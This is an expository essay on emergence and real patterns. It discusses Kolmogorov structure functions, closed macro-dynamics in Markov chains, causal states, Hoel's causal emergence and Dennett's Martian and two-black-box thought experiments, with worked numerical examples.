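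At a model length of 100 bits, the curve drops by more than 5,000 bits. After that it falls one bit at a time until nothing is left. (If a model may list the types of only some blocks, the drop becomes a steep slope, with a saving of about 53 bits for each type listed.)

A second drop would mean that some of what this model treats as noise has a pattern that only a longer model can describe. For example, the exceptional bits, such as the ones in a block of mostly zeros, might occur only in the same 20 places in every block, with a 50 per cent chance at each. Listing those places takes another 69 bits. The remainder is then only 2,000 bits, because the other 80 places in each block are fully predictable. The curve would fall slowly from 4,690 to about 4,620 as the model grew from 100 to 169 bits, and then drop to 2,000. The 100-bit model would still be correct, but it would treat more of the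 string as noise.

Kolmogorov's function, however, allows any finite set as a model, which changes the result for the original string. One such model is the set of all strings in which every block has either few ones or many. The model doesn't specify which blocks are which. Describing it takes a few dozen bits, and giving the string's position in the set takes about 4,790 more. The curve therefore drops almost at once, and listing the 100 block types only moves 100 bits from the position to the model. By this measure, the sophistication of the string is a few dozen bits, and the block types are noise.

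That is sensible, since a coin decided the types. But predicting the next bit of a block requires knowing its type, and predictions that use the type are right 90 per cent of the time. Sophistication separates the general rule from the accidents of one string, some of which are very useful for prediction.

### Emergent levels as drops in the curve

Bédard and Bergeron propose that emergence occurs when the curve for observed data has several drops. Each drop corresponds to a model that captures regularities which shorter models miss. They prove that each of these models can be computed from the data with only a short hint, so almost all the information in the model is about the data. The height of a drop measures how much more redundancy the new model removes. Most of the information in the simpler models is also in the more complex ones.

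Bédard and Bergeron's proposal would answer McAllister's complaint about effective complexity. *Effective Complexity* (2020), a reply to McAllister with the same main title as Gell-Mann and Lloyd's chapter, explains his argument that a thing has no single set of relevant regularities and so no single value of effective complexity. Someone who studies tides treats the waves as noise, and someone who studies waves does not. Under the proposal, both people use the same curve. They can choose the length of their model, but the data determine where the curve drops. Dennett's gamblers Jones and Brown could likewise have stopped at two different drops, and neither drop would depend on how much error a gambler will accept.

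The data still depend on what somebody decided to measure. Bédard and Bergeron accept this but reply that any record comes from some real process. If a dishonest scientist makes up the bits, a good enough model of them will describe what was going on in the scientist's brain. This makes the drops objective once the record exists, but two laboratories can still record different things about the same gas and find different levels in it.

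Bédard and Bergeron illustrate the proposal with a simulated gas, in which particles move around a square grid and pass through one another. A pseudo-random number generator sets the starting positions and directions, and the data record the positions at each step. One model contains the rules of motion, the grid size, the number of particles and the number of steps, and treats the starting state as noise. They conjecture that the curve drops again at a longer model that includes the generator and leaves only its seed as noise. If the programmer typed a long enough seed, there might be another drop at a model that also includes the programmer's preference for certain keys.

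But if any set can be a model, these later drops probably do not exist. We can run every program of at most $m$ bits for some fixed number of steps, say $2^{100}$, and collect everything they print. This set has fewer than $2^{m+1}$ members, and the instructions for building it are very short, since they only need to specify $m$ and the number of steps. If the shortest program for the gas data has $m$ bits and finishes in time, the data are in the set, and the two-part code is only slightly longer than $m$ bits. The curve has then already reached its lower limit, with a model that does not describe the gas or the generator.

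*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) gives a much more general result, showing that the curve settles almost immediately for any string that contains little information about the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. Leonid Levin has postulated that strings with a lot of this information cannot be found in nature. From the result and the postulate, Epstein concludes that the unrestricted function provides no information about whether a model of physical data is good or bad.

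A theorem in Vereshchagin and Shen (2015), *Algorithmic statistics revisited*, supports the same conclusion without the postulate, at least for data from simple random processes. If a model may be $d$ bits longer than the description of the process that produced the data, the chance that even the best such model leaves a substantial regularity unexplained is at most $2^{-d}$, apart from logarithmic corrections. For $d = 20$, $2^{-d}$ is less than one in a million.

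Bédard and Bergeron recognize part of the problem: late drops require programs with unthinkably long running times, and the universe is only 14 billion years old. One possibility they consider is that natural systems have only relatively shallow models. In that case, a gas would not be emergent by their definition, and hardly anything else in nature would be. The definition can still be useful if we restrict the models, as in the first version of the block example, but the drops then depend on the restriction as well as on the data. McAllister could fairly object that the observer is still making a choice, now about which restriction to use.

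### Choosing the class of models

One restriction is to accept only what Vereshchagin and Shen call strong models. A model for $x$ is strong if a short program computes it from $x$ and also halts on every other string. Such a program in effect sorts all strings into groups, so a strong model is close to being one cell of a simple coarse-graining. This restriction excludes some very artificial models, whose information is about how many short programs halt. It does not exclude the catch-all set of program outputs, because any set with a short description is strong.

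A narrower class can exclude the catch-all set but may also exclude real structure. In *Orbits as Strong Models*, Banerjee (2026) studies models based on symmetry, which group two strings together if some transformation turns one into the other. Some strings have a simple structure that no linear symmetry reveals, and any collection of symmetries small enough to search will miss some simple structure. A failed search therefore shows that the string has little structure of that kind, but it may still be far from random.

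In practice, people usually avoid arbitrary sets by using minimum description length, a method that Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. It minimises the sum that Gładziejewski used, the length of a model plus the length of the data given the model, but only over a chosen family of models whose code lengths a computer can calculate. Epstein gives the example of Markov chains, which predict each bit from the previous $k$ bits. Each time $k$ increases by one, the number of probabilities in the model doubles. A larger $k$ therefore reduces the sum only if it shortens the data's description by more bits than it adds to the model's, which keeps the model from fitting noise.

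For the block string, the amount counted as noise depends heavily on the choice of family. A chain with a one-bit memory needs only two probabilities. It captures the fact that neighbouring bits agree nearly 82 per cent of the time, but leaves about 6,900 bits as noise. Chains with longer memories do better, but they cannot represent the rule that the type can change only after every hundredth bit. A family that includes blocks needs only about 4,800 bits in total. Two people could therefore apply the method correctly to the same string and disagree by about 2,000 bits about how much of it is noise.

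People often know something about where the data came from, so the choice of models is not always arbitrary. Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of a message sent over a noisy channel that flips some of its bits. Each natural model is then the set of strings that differ from a possible original message by at most a certain number of bits. Dennett's frames fit this description, and anyone who knew how his program added noise would have a good reason to use such models. The split between structure and noise then depends on a claim about the channel that further evidence could support or refute. That claim seems a better basis for the split than the observer's preferences or a set that contains the output of every short program.

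### Finding the curve, and going beyond one string

As with Kolmogorov complexity, no program can compute the structure function for an arbitrary string, but a computer can search for better and better models. Bédard and Bergeron compare this search to the progress of science, in which nobody can prove that the current theory is the best possible. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* adds that a search can approach the best model but cannot approach the number that measures how well the model fits in the same way. Vereshchagin and Shen report that no algorithm can reliably find where the curve settles to within a tenth of the string's length, even if it is given the string's exact complexity. The strings that defeat such algorithms may be very unusual, though. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), highly sophisticated strings exist but nobody can point to a particular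 one, and many objects that look complex lose their complexity when programs have unlimited running time.

The function also describes only one fixed string. *Algorithmic statistics* points out that someone who studies oil prices is usually more interested in predicting next month's prices than in fitting a model to past ones. Even a short model that leaves only noise unexplained may not be projectible.

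The Bactra Review makes a related criticism of Dennett, who also considers single signals. Reproducing a particular record of coin tosses takes about one bit per toss, but producing more records of the same kind only requires tossing a coin. A model of the process does not have to store the noise, and anyone can test the model on what the process does next.

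## When large-scale variables predict their own future

Suppose a gas is sloshing back and forth in a long box, and someone records the average density of the left half. This number summarises where the gas is, but it is a poor guide to the density a moment later. When the two halves are equally full, for example, the gas could be flowing either way. Recording the average velocity as well removes this ambiguity.

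Large-scale variables have closed macro-dynamics if their present values predict their future values as well as the microstate would. The density alone compresses a snapshot of the gas but lacks this property. Carroll and Parola express the property as an agreement between two routes to a forecast. We can let the microstate evolve and then coarse-grain the result, or we can coarse-grain first and then apply a law for macrostates. The routes agree when

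$$\Phi(E_{\text{micro}}(x)) = E_{\text{macro}}(\Phi(x))$$

where $x$ is the microstate, $\Phi$ is the coarse-graining, and the two $E$s are the laws at each level. If the laws involve chance, the two routes have to give the same probabilities.

### A chain with four states

A Markov chain is a system that moves at random from state to state, with chances that depend only on its present state. Suppose a chain has the states $a_1$, $a_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and we group the $a$-states as A and the $b$-states as B. The chance of being in A at the next step is 0.8 from either $a$-state and 0.3 from either $b$-state.

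The groups then have a law of their own. A leads to A with chance 0.8 and to B with chance 0.2, while B leads to A with chance 0.3 and to B with chance 0.7. Someone who knows only that the system is in A can calculate that it will be in A two ticks later with chance 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. Learning that the system is in $a_1$ would not change this figure. Mathematicians call such a grouping lumpable. The condition is that any two states $x$ and $y$ in the same group have the same total chance of moving to each group $G$:

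$$\sum_{z \in G} p(z \mid x) = \sum_{z \in G} p(z \mid y)$$

The effect of lowering $a_2$'s chance of leading to A from 0.8 to 0.6 depends on what happens inside A. We will assume that a system keeps the same $a$-state while it remains in A, and that a system arriving from B is equally likely to enter either one. Just after it arrives, its chance of remaining for the next tick is 0.7. But systems in $a_2$ tend to leave sooner, so the longer a system has been in A, the more likely it is to be in $a_1$. Its chance of remaining rises to about 0.71 after one tick and about 0.79 after ten. Someone who cannot see the $a$-states can therefore improve the forecast by counting how long the system has been in A.

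Suppose instead that the system picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ afresh at every tick it spends in A, with equal chances. The group's past then doesn't improve the forecast, because the chance of remaining in A is always 0.7. The groups still do not have closed dynamics, since someone who can see the $a$-state can forecast more accurately, putting the chance at either 0.8 or 0.6. The 0.7 is also wrong at the first step if someone deliberately starts the system in $a_1$. Mathematicians distinguish strong lumpability, which holds however the system starts, from weak lumpability, which holds only for some starting conditions.

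Few large-scale laws in science are exactly closed. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, measure how far the dynamics are from being closed by the largest disagreement between the two routes to a forecast, and call them approximately closed if this disagreement stays within a chosen tolerance. In the altered chain, a law that always gives 0.7 as the chance of remaining in A is never wrong by more than 0.1, which would be accurate enough for many purposes.

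### Grouping pasts by the futures they predict

The four-state example starts with the groups already chosen. Computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and others have developed since 1989, provides a way to find suitable groups. It sorts the possible pasts of a process into causal states. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if and only if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

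$$\Pr(\text{future} \mid \text{past}_1) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid \text{past}_2)$$

Causal states make up the smallest model that predicts as well as any other, which is the result that Shalizi and Crutchfield proved.

In the original chain, the record of groups has two causal states, one for pasts that end in A and one for pasts that end in B. In the version where the system keeps its $a$-state, it has infinitely many, because each length of stay in A gives a slightly different forecast. A forecaster could merge most of them while losing little accuracy. An observer whose instrument distinguishes $a_1$ from $a_2$ would need only three states: $a_1$, $a_2$ and B.

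Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, use causal states to ask whether thermodynamic macrostates are objective. Some physicists have held that entropy only measures our ignorance of the molecules. Shalizi and Moore reply that on this view "an ice-cube melts when I become sufficiently ignorant of it". But if macrostates were purely objective, there should be only one correct level of description, and physicists have well-tested theories at several.

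They answer that observers choose what to measure, and the system's dynamics then determine what else they need to track. If a measured variable's past helps to predict its future even when its present value is known, the description is incomplete. For example, a magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it was exposed to before, but an observer who also measures its present magnetisation can ignore that history. A description can also include detail that doesn't help prediction. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals are the same when turned end to end, so recording which end pointed up would only add random data. For any initial choice of measurements, a unique coarsest set of states predicts them optimally.

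Choosing different variables to predict can lead to different states. A fluid's total energy is very unlikely to predict its density at each point, and predicting the totals takes far less detail than the density at each point provides. Both descriptions can be closed, and Shalizi and Moore do not regard either as more objective. This fits Ladyman and Ross's idea that existence is relative to scale, but it also means that closure alone does not determine a single list of what exists.

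Shalizi and Moore also compare levels by their predictive efficiency, the fraction of the information in a state that bears on the future. Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure. Specifying its internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help predict the energy a millisecond later, so the efficiency is 0.87. Specifying the microstate takes $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ bits, and only about half of them help predict the microstate even a nanosecond later. They say a coarse-grained level emerges from a finer one if it has the higher efficiency.

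We need an additional measure of this kind because closure is easy to achieve. If we put every microstate into one macrostate, we can predict with certainty that the system will still be in that macrostate tomorrow, but the prediction is useless.

### Informational, causal and computational closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, apply causal states to two levels at once. Their model is computer software. When a program sets $c = a + b$, the value of $c$ depends on $a$ and $b$ but not on the details of the electrons in the transistors. They ask when a natural system has a large-scale level that is independent of its small-scale details in the same way, and they define three kinds of closure:

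- **Informational closure.** The microscopic past gives no more information about the macroscopic future than the macroscopic past does.
- **Causal closure.** If we sort microscopic pasts by the macroscopic futures they predict, the resulting states match the macroscopic level's own causal states one to one.
- **Computational closure.** The causal states of the macroscopic level are a coarse-graining of the causal states of the microscopic level.

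Informational and causal closure are provably equivalent. For coarse-grainings of the present microstate, either one implies computational closure, but computational closure does not imply them. The three versions of the four-state chain show the difference.

| Version of the chain | Does the group's past improve the forecast? | Does the microstate improve it further? | Informational and causal closure | Computational closure |
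|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both $a$-states lead to A with chance 0.8 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chances 0.8 and 0.6, system keeps its $a$-state | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chances 0.8 and 0.6, system picks its $a$-state afresh | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last version, A and B are the causal states of the group record, and each is made up of whole causal states from the level below, so a theorist could obtain the large-scale model by simplifying the small-scale one. But the large-scale model still omits something that affects the large-scale future. Computational closure is therefore weaker than closed macro-dynamics as defined here, while informational closure is much the same as closed macro-dynamics.

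Despite its name, causal closure is guaranteed to describe the effects of interventions only if the microscopic description includes everything relevant, as Rosas and colleagues point out. Otherwise, it is a statement about prediction.

Rosas and colleagues also find that informational closure is too broad a criterion. If part of a system is random noise, nothing predicts the noise, so the microstate predicts it no better than its own past does, and the noise counts as closed. They therefore compare levels by their causal states, which group together pasts that predict the same thing. All pasts of the noise predict the same thing, so the noise has a single causal state and falls into the same trivial class as the macrostate that contains everything. Under this comparison, two exact copies of a process also count as one computation.

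### Viruses and trout-turkeys

Franklin and Robertson, in *Emerging into the Rainforest*, use a similar condition as a test for existence. They want scientists to be able to explain a virus completely in terms of its molecules without having to conclude that there are no viruses. They accept emergent entities as real, and count an entity as emergent if and only if it takes part in novel dependencies that screen off lower-level details.

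Screening off has two parts. Let $M$ be a large-scale fact, $L$ the lower-level details that underlie it, and $F$ a later large-scale fact. The details must matter when we know nothing else, and they must make almost no difference once we know $M$:

$$P(F \mid L) > P(F) \quad \text{and} \quad P(F \mid M, L) \approx P(F \mid M)$$

The motion of the molecules in a kettle affects whether the water boils, but once we know the temperature, it makes no difference if two molecules swap places. In the original four-state chain, being in A screens off whether the system is in $a_1$ or $a_2$. Franklin and Robertson require only approximate equality, because most large-scale laws have exceptions. For instance, a few unusual arrangements of molecules do not lead a gas towards equilibrium. Total cholesterol fails the test as a cause of heart disease, because the proportions of high-density and low-density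 cholesterol still matter when we know the total.

A dependency is novel if it differs in type from the lower-level dependencies that underlie it. For example, when two stars orbit each other while moving around a black hole, their joint centre of mass screens off their individual positions, since it is enough to predict the path of the pair. But the same law of gravity governs both the pair and each star, so Franklin and Robertson do not count the pair as a further entity. They do count a gas as one, because the equation for its approach to equilibrium has a direction in time, unlike the laws for its particles.

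The tobacco mosaic virus passes both tests. It is a rod made of 2,130 identical protein subunits around a strand of RNA, and it causes mottling on tobacco leaves. If we know the virus is active, we can predict the mottling without listing its amino acids. The dependency is also novel, since the amino acids cannot infect a plant on their own, and the same parts in the wrong arrangement would be inert. If biologists discovered several subtypes with different structures and effects on the leaves, Franklin and Robertson would no longer count the virus as a single kind, because it would have no causal powers beyond those of its subtypes.

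In the main version of the example, a trout-turkey consists of a whole trout and a whole turkey, which need not be near each other. To predict its location, we have to predict where each animal will go and combine the results, because no law about trout-turkeys lets us skip this step. Likewise, to predict the centre of mass of all philosophers of science, we have to predict where each philosopher will go.

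This argument works for the average location of the two animals, but less well if we describe a trout-turkey by listing the state of each animal. Those states screen off the animals' molecules, so the trout-turkey would pass that part of the test. Franklin and Robertson would then have to reject the trout-turkey for lack of novelty, as they reject the pair of stars, because its behaviour follows from one law for trout and another for turkeys. They also set aside the "grue" problem of why "trout" is a better variable than "trout-turkey". The test therefore assumes that we can already recognise genuine large-scale laws.

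Franklin and Robertson regard novel dependencies that screen off details as real patterns, and they think screening off explains why such patterns are compressible. They do not need the bit counts in Ladyman and Ross's definition, and they do not require a pattern to add predictions that the lower level could not provide.

### Carroll and Parola's types of emergence

Carroll and Parola classify cases of emergence by how the large-scale theory relates to the small-scale one. They avoid asking whether large-scale behaviour is novel or surprising, because people can disagree about that.

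| Type | Relation between the theories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The two routes to a forecast agree, and the small-scale theory need not divide the system into parts | Classical mechanics as a limit of quantum mechanics |
| 1a, direct | Each large-scale part consists of a local collection of small-scale parts, and a simple rule connects them | The Earth's centre of mass, or a fluid |
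| 1b, incompressible | As in 1a, but the rule has no short statement | A glider |
| 2, nonlocal | Large-scale variables depend on widely scattered small-scale parts, or interact in ways that seem nonlocal from below | A treaty between countries |
| 3, augmented | Some large-scale variables do not depend on the small-scale state at all | Some theories of consciousness |

In Types 0 to 2, the microstate fixes the macrostate. Type 3 corresponds to what philosophers call strong emergence. Carroll and Parola suggest that its extra variables might affect matter only in certain large systems, so experiments on a few particles would never reveal them. They see no reason in current physics to expect this, but their proposal shows what a believer in strong emergence would have to add.

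The distinction between 1a and 1b is less clear. Carroll and Parola put gliders in 1b because the definition of a glider is hardly shorter than a list of the cells involved. But that list is very short, so the definition is simple even though it is incompressible.

Carroll and Parola's classification also conflicts with Franklin and Robertson's test. Carroll and Parola treat the Earth's centre of mass as a standard case of emergence, since astronomers can ignore almost everything else about the Earth and still predict its orbit. But an orbiting planet fails the novelty condition, just as the pair of stars does, because gravity acts on the planet the same way it acts on its parts. Franklin and Robertson could still accept the Earth on other grounds, such as its weather. However, the novelty condition excludes centres of gravity, even though they are extremely useful for prediction and were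 Dennett's own model of a good abstraction.

### Whether a large-scale model can carry more causal information

If a large-scale level is closed, predicting it doesn't require the microstate. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has made a stronger claim, that a large-scale model can carry more causal information than the complete small-scale model. He calls this causal emergence. Part of the motivation is that many arrangements of the air molecules in a room would make a thermostat read 20°C, so the reading requires that temperature but no particular arrangement.

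Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures causal information by imagining an experiment. Someone sets the system to each of its states equally often and observes the next state. The effective information is the number of bits that the intervention provides about its effect:

$$EI = H(E) - H(E \mid C)$$

Here $H(E)$ is the uncertainty about the effect before we know the intervention, and $H(E \mid C)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

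His example has eight states. Each of the first seven leads to any of those seven with equal chance, and the eighth always leads to itself. With equal interventions, all eight effects are equally likely, so $H(E)$ is 3 bits. In seven cases out of eight, the next state could still be any of seven, which leaves $\log_2 7$ bits of uncertainty. The effective information is therefore

$$3 - \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2 7 \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}$$

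Hoel gives 0.55 bits for the small-scale model. Grouping the first seven states into one macrostate produces a large-scale model with two states, each of which always leads to itself. Intervening equally often on the two therefore provides exactly 1 bit, and Hoel concludes that the large-scale model carries more causal information.

The objection is that the two calculations describe different experiments. The eighth state receives one in eight interventions in the small-scale experiment, but half of them in the large-scale one. If we keep the interventions the same, the gain disappears.

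| Interventions | Small-scale model | Large-scale model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal over the eight states | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Equal over the two groups | 1 bit | 1 bit |

This holds beyond the example. By the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, coarse-graining an experiment's causes and effects cannot increase the information they provide about each other.

Hoel defends equal weights on the grounds that they reveal a model's causal structure independently of how often each state occurs, much as a randomised trial does. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, add that all the measures of causation they examine require some such choice. Using the natural frequencies would give up the advantage of intervening over observing. This is a good reason to use equal weights within a model, but not to credit the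 large-scale model with information that an experimenter could also get from the small-scale one by choosing the eighth state half the time.

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that the theory should not depend on equal weights, and replaces effective information with a score built from two quantities. Determinism is high when a cause has few possible effects. Specificity is high when different causes have different effects. The score for a model with $n$ states is

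$$CP = \text{determinism} + \text{specificity} - 1 = \left(1 - \frac{H(E \mid C)}{\log_2 n}\right) + \frac{H(E)}{\log_2 n} - 1$$

He still recommends equal weights at each level. Otherwise, he argues, anyone studying a light switch and a bulb would have to weight them by their numbers of atoms. But he reports that large-scale gains also appear with other weights, including how often each state actually occurs.

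The eight-state example agrees with him. Even if the interventions are equal over the eight states at both levels, the small-scale model scores 0.18 and the large-scale model scores 0.54. The formula shows why. It simplifies to

$$CP = \frac{H(E) - H(E \mid C)}{\log_2 n}$$

so both models have the same 0.54 bits of information, but the small-scale score divides it by 3 and the large-scale score divides it by 1. The new measure is therefore closer to Shalizi and Moore's predictive efficiency than to an amount of information. A large-scale model can waste less detail than a small-scale one, which is a real advantage, but it does not follow that the model contains causal information missing from the level below.

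In the revision, Hoel also follows a series of increasingly coarse descriptions and credits each one with whatever it adds to the score, instead of looking for a single best level. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends this to every possible grouping of a system's states. A system with only eight states has 4,140 groupings. In one system with five states, only five of the 52 groupings improve on the finer descriptions below them. The grouping that contributes most separates the state where the system starts, the states it cycles through and the states where it ends up. Jansma and Hoel still use equal weights at each scale.

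Hoel argues that closure, including the kind Rosas and colleagues study, identifies valid descriptions but does not measure what they contribute. For example, a macrostate that contains everything is closed but adds nothing. Rosas and colleagues already set that case aside as trivial, but their framework does not give each level a causal score. Closure matters to Hoel's theory too. Liu and Zhang report the criticism that maximizing effective information can select a grouping whose dynamics are not closed. Hoel avoided this problem in 2025 by discarding groupings inconsistent with the small-scale dynamics before calculating any scores.

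Hoel accepts that causal emergence disappears if every microstate leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one. In Newtonian mechanics, a sealed box of gas behaves this way. The full description of the molecules already has the highest possible score, so the temperature can't add anything, even though it still predicts its own future and so satisfies closure. Hoel replies that only a model of the entire universe could be free of uncertainty, and that nobody could intervene on the universe from outside. Causal emergence can therefore still occur in the models scientists actually use, but the gain then depends on the uncertainty in those models.

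## Whether an unlimited predictor could do without large-scale patterns

Suppose a predictor knew the exact microstate of the world and all its laws, and had unlimited memory and time. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a similar intellect two centuries ago. The predictor would have none of the uncertainty on which Hoel's causal gains depend, and it would not need the savings in computation that make gliders useful. If it could foresee everything without ever thinking of a gas or a belief, then gases and beliefs may be no more than aids for people who cannot calculate well enough.

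### Nozick's Martians

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, answers a version of this objection that he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance has beliefs. A lectern looks like a counterexample, because we could correctly predict that it will not move by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that this gives us no predictive power we did not already have, whereas the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and computers will do.

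That reply makes it seem that people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers with human limitations. Nozick imagined Martians who find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. They see Wall Street only as vast numbers of particles, and they can use physics to predict days in advance which ink marks will appear on the paper tape labelled "Closing Dow Jones Industrial Average", an index of the share prices of thirty large American companies. They gain nothing by attributing beliefs to brokers, just as we gain nothing by attributing them to lecterns.

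Nozick's example concerned beliefs, but the same reasoning threatens fluids, gliders and every other large-scale pattern. In general form, it has three premises:

1. The microstate and the laws fix everything that will happen.
2. The Martians know the microstate and the laws, and can calculate what follows from them.
3. If such a predictor never needs something in order to predict, that thing is not part of the world.

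Dennett sets aside the possibility that quantum physics involves chance. Chance would make little difference, because the Martians could calculate exact probabilities instead, and nobody else's forecasts would be better. The objection is most interesting if we assume that a device could know and calculate this much, whether or not any real one could.

The remaining premise, about need, is false as it stands. The Martians could describe each atom by its position and velocity, or by its position and momentum. Both descriptions give the same predictions, so the Martians could do without either one of velocity and momentum. By the premise, neither is part of the world. One could reply that velocity and momentum are the same fact in two notations, but that implies a thing can be part of the world even if a predictor never refers to it under that name. A defender of gases can say something similar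 about pressure, which the atoms' positions and velocities also determine.

### The order for 500 shares

Dennett argues that Martians with unlimited predictive power would still be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords as he speaks. Countless other movements, including those of a different broker, would have had just about the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see this, Dennett says, they have failed to see a real pattern. He compares them to someone who does not understand an engine because they do not realise that many different devices could replace a spark plug without affecting the engine's performance.

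An unlimited predictor can also consider variations on the case. It can give the broker a different voice, replace him with a colleague or have him call from another telephone, and calculate the rest of the day each time. This leaves open whether the predictor has the pattern or only the means to compute it.

The simulations by themselves produce an enormous list of starting microstates, each paired with a later one. The later microstates may all differ, since even a slightly different voice leaves the air in the room moving differently. They are alike only in such things as the price of the shares and how many the client now owns, so the predictor has to compare them in those terms to notice any similarity. It can then group the starting microstates by their effects on the market, much as causal states group the pasts of a process by the futures they predict. One of these groups would correspond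 roughly to somebody ordering 500 shares.

A predictor that has done this sorting has the pattern, whatever name it uses. One that has only run the simulations is like someone who knows the axioms of geometry but has never thought of Pythagoras's theorem. Dennett's reply is therefore right about Martians who calculate only what will actually happen, but it doesn't identify anything that an unlimited predictor couldn't find out, nor does it need to. The sorting works because the market responds in nearly the same way to many different movements, and that was already true before anyone ran a simulation.

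### The two black boxes

In *Get Real*, Dennett calls a later example an improvement on the Martians. The story, which he first published in 1995, is about scientists who can explain every event in a system but not the regularity that the events display.

In *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett 2010), a copper wire connects two large boxes. Box A has two buttons, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Pressing button *a* makes the red light flash, and button *b* makes the green light flash. Each press sends a string of 10,000 bits down the wire, but the scientists studying the boxes never see the same string twice. They open the boxes and find a supercomputer in each. They can follow any string through billions of operations to the light it turns on, and they find nothing unusual. Yet they cannot work out what the red strings have in common, so they can find out a new string's colour only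 by running it through box B or simulating the run. If they alter a red or green string, the amber light nearly always comes on.

Eventually the two programmers who built the boxes explain them. Each had spent years filling a computer with facts about the world. Button *a* makes box A pick a statement that is true according to its stored facts, translate it into English and send it. Button *b* does the same with a false statement. Box B checks what it receives against its own facts and flashes red for a true sentence, green for a false one and amber for a string that is not a proper English sentence. After hearing this, anyone can make box B flash red by encoding a sentence such as "Whales don't fly" and sending it.

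Dennett grants that some extremely complicated description of the bits alone would also pick out the red strings. An unlimited predictor could run all $2^{10{,}000}$ possible strings through copies of box B and tabulate their colours. But the table would not explain why the two boxes agree despite being different makes of computer, running different programs and storing their facts in different internal languages. They agree because their builders gave both boxes truths about the same world.

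An unlimited predictor could also discover this. It could simulate the years in which the programmers worked and notice that both entered the same baseball statistics and national histories. But to notice this, it would have to group keystrokes made in two separate rooms by what they were about. The example improves on the stockbroker because the scientists can already make every individual prediction and still have a question that any scientist would want answered. It gives reason to think that the answer refers to what the strings mean, but not that an unlimited predictor couldn't find it.

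Dennett adds that the difficulty extends beyond meaning. It would be just as hard to specify, in purely physical terms, what is common to all the sounds that listeners hear as an English "r", or to all the things that look red.

### The wine and the car

*True Believers* also describes a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. From what she says, the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating the whole journey, including how the car slows down at an intersection five miles from the house and so avoids a collision.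 The Earthling knows nothing about the intersection. The Martian wonders how the Earthling knew that the person who got out to buy the bottle would get back in. Dennett says the Earthling's success would look like magic to anyone who cannot think in terms of beliefs and desires.

When Dennett presented the example in Oxford, an audience member pointed out that the Martian could include the Earthling in the calculation. The Martian would then predict the Earthling's forecast and not be surprised by it. Dennett agreed but replied that the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism so cut off from the traffic could produce a true sentence about it.

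In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (2020), McGregor and Chrisley object that the Martian's bafflement has nothing to do with beliefs. An Earthling watching a rock roll down a rugged slope sees nothing for it to get stuck on, and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who can only simulate the rock's exact path, bump by bump, would find this prediction just as miraculous. The Earthling starts from where the rock will end up and works out what must happen in between.

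They give a small calculation to show how such reasoning works. Someone releases a ball, which comes out of either a left or a right chute. Half of the releases favour the left chute and half the right, and the ball goes the way its release favours 99 per cent of the time. An object they call the blob ends up under the same chute as the ball 90 per cent of the time. In 100 typical trials, the ball goes against its release about once, and the blob ends up under the wrong chute about ten times. Even if all 11 of these failures fell among the 50 leftward releases, the blob would still go left in 39 of them. Someone who sees a leftward release can therefore be at least 78 per cent confident that the blob will go left, without knowing what moves it.

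The Earthling's forecast about the car is similar. He is confident about where the car will end up, so he needs to know very little about the route. An unlimited predictor could find out why this works by simulating the hour many times with different traffic. In most simulations, the car would still arrive with the wine. McGregor and Chrisley add that a Martian could learn to reason this way about rocks and still be unable to reason about beliefs, so the two cases still differ. But their objection does show that the Earthling's prediction seems magical because Dennett restricts the Martian to one method of prediction.

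The Earthling's prediction is less reliable than the Martian's. Dennett calls it "a bit risky", and the Martian would have known if the car was going to crash. The Earthling's advantage is that he needs only a few sentences from a telephone call, while the Martian needs the state of every vehicle that might get in the way.

### Treating a rival as an agent

Dennett points out a flaw in his own story. To compete with the Earthling, the Martian has to treat him as having beliefs, such as the one expressed in his forecast, and desires, such as the desire to win. It is then odd that the Martian can't see Mrs Gardner the same way. Dennett suggests a repair in which the Earthling learns Martian and enters the contest in disguise. He also thinks the flaw shows that, although the Martians might fail to recognise people as agents, they could not lack the concept of an agent. Beings who observe, theorise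 and communicate have to apply that concept to themselves and to one another.

This may be true of Martians, but it is a poor defence against the general objection. An unlimited predictor could be a calculation that takes in one microstate and puts out another, with no rivals to bet against. Dennett doubts that we would call a being intelligent if it had no use for communicating or predicting, but the objection requires only correct predictions. The reply is also limited to beliefs and desires. Two Martians who bet against each other must treat each other as agents, but they don't need concepts for other large-scale patterns, such as viscosity.

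### What the Martians are predicting

A more general difficulty is that the closing Dow Jones figure the Martians predict is itself a coarse-grained quantity. Many sets of share prices give the same index, and many arrangements of ink molecules print the same digits. The Martians can work out where the ink molecules will be by applying physics to the particles, but to get a closing figure from those positions, they also need a rule that sorts arrangements of ink into digits.

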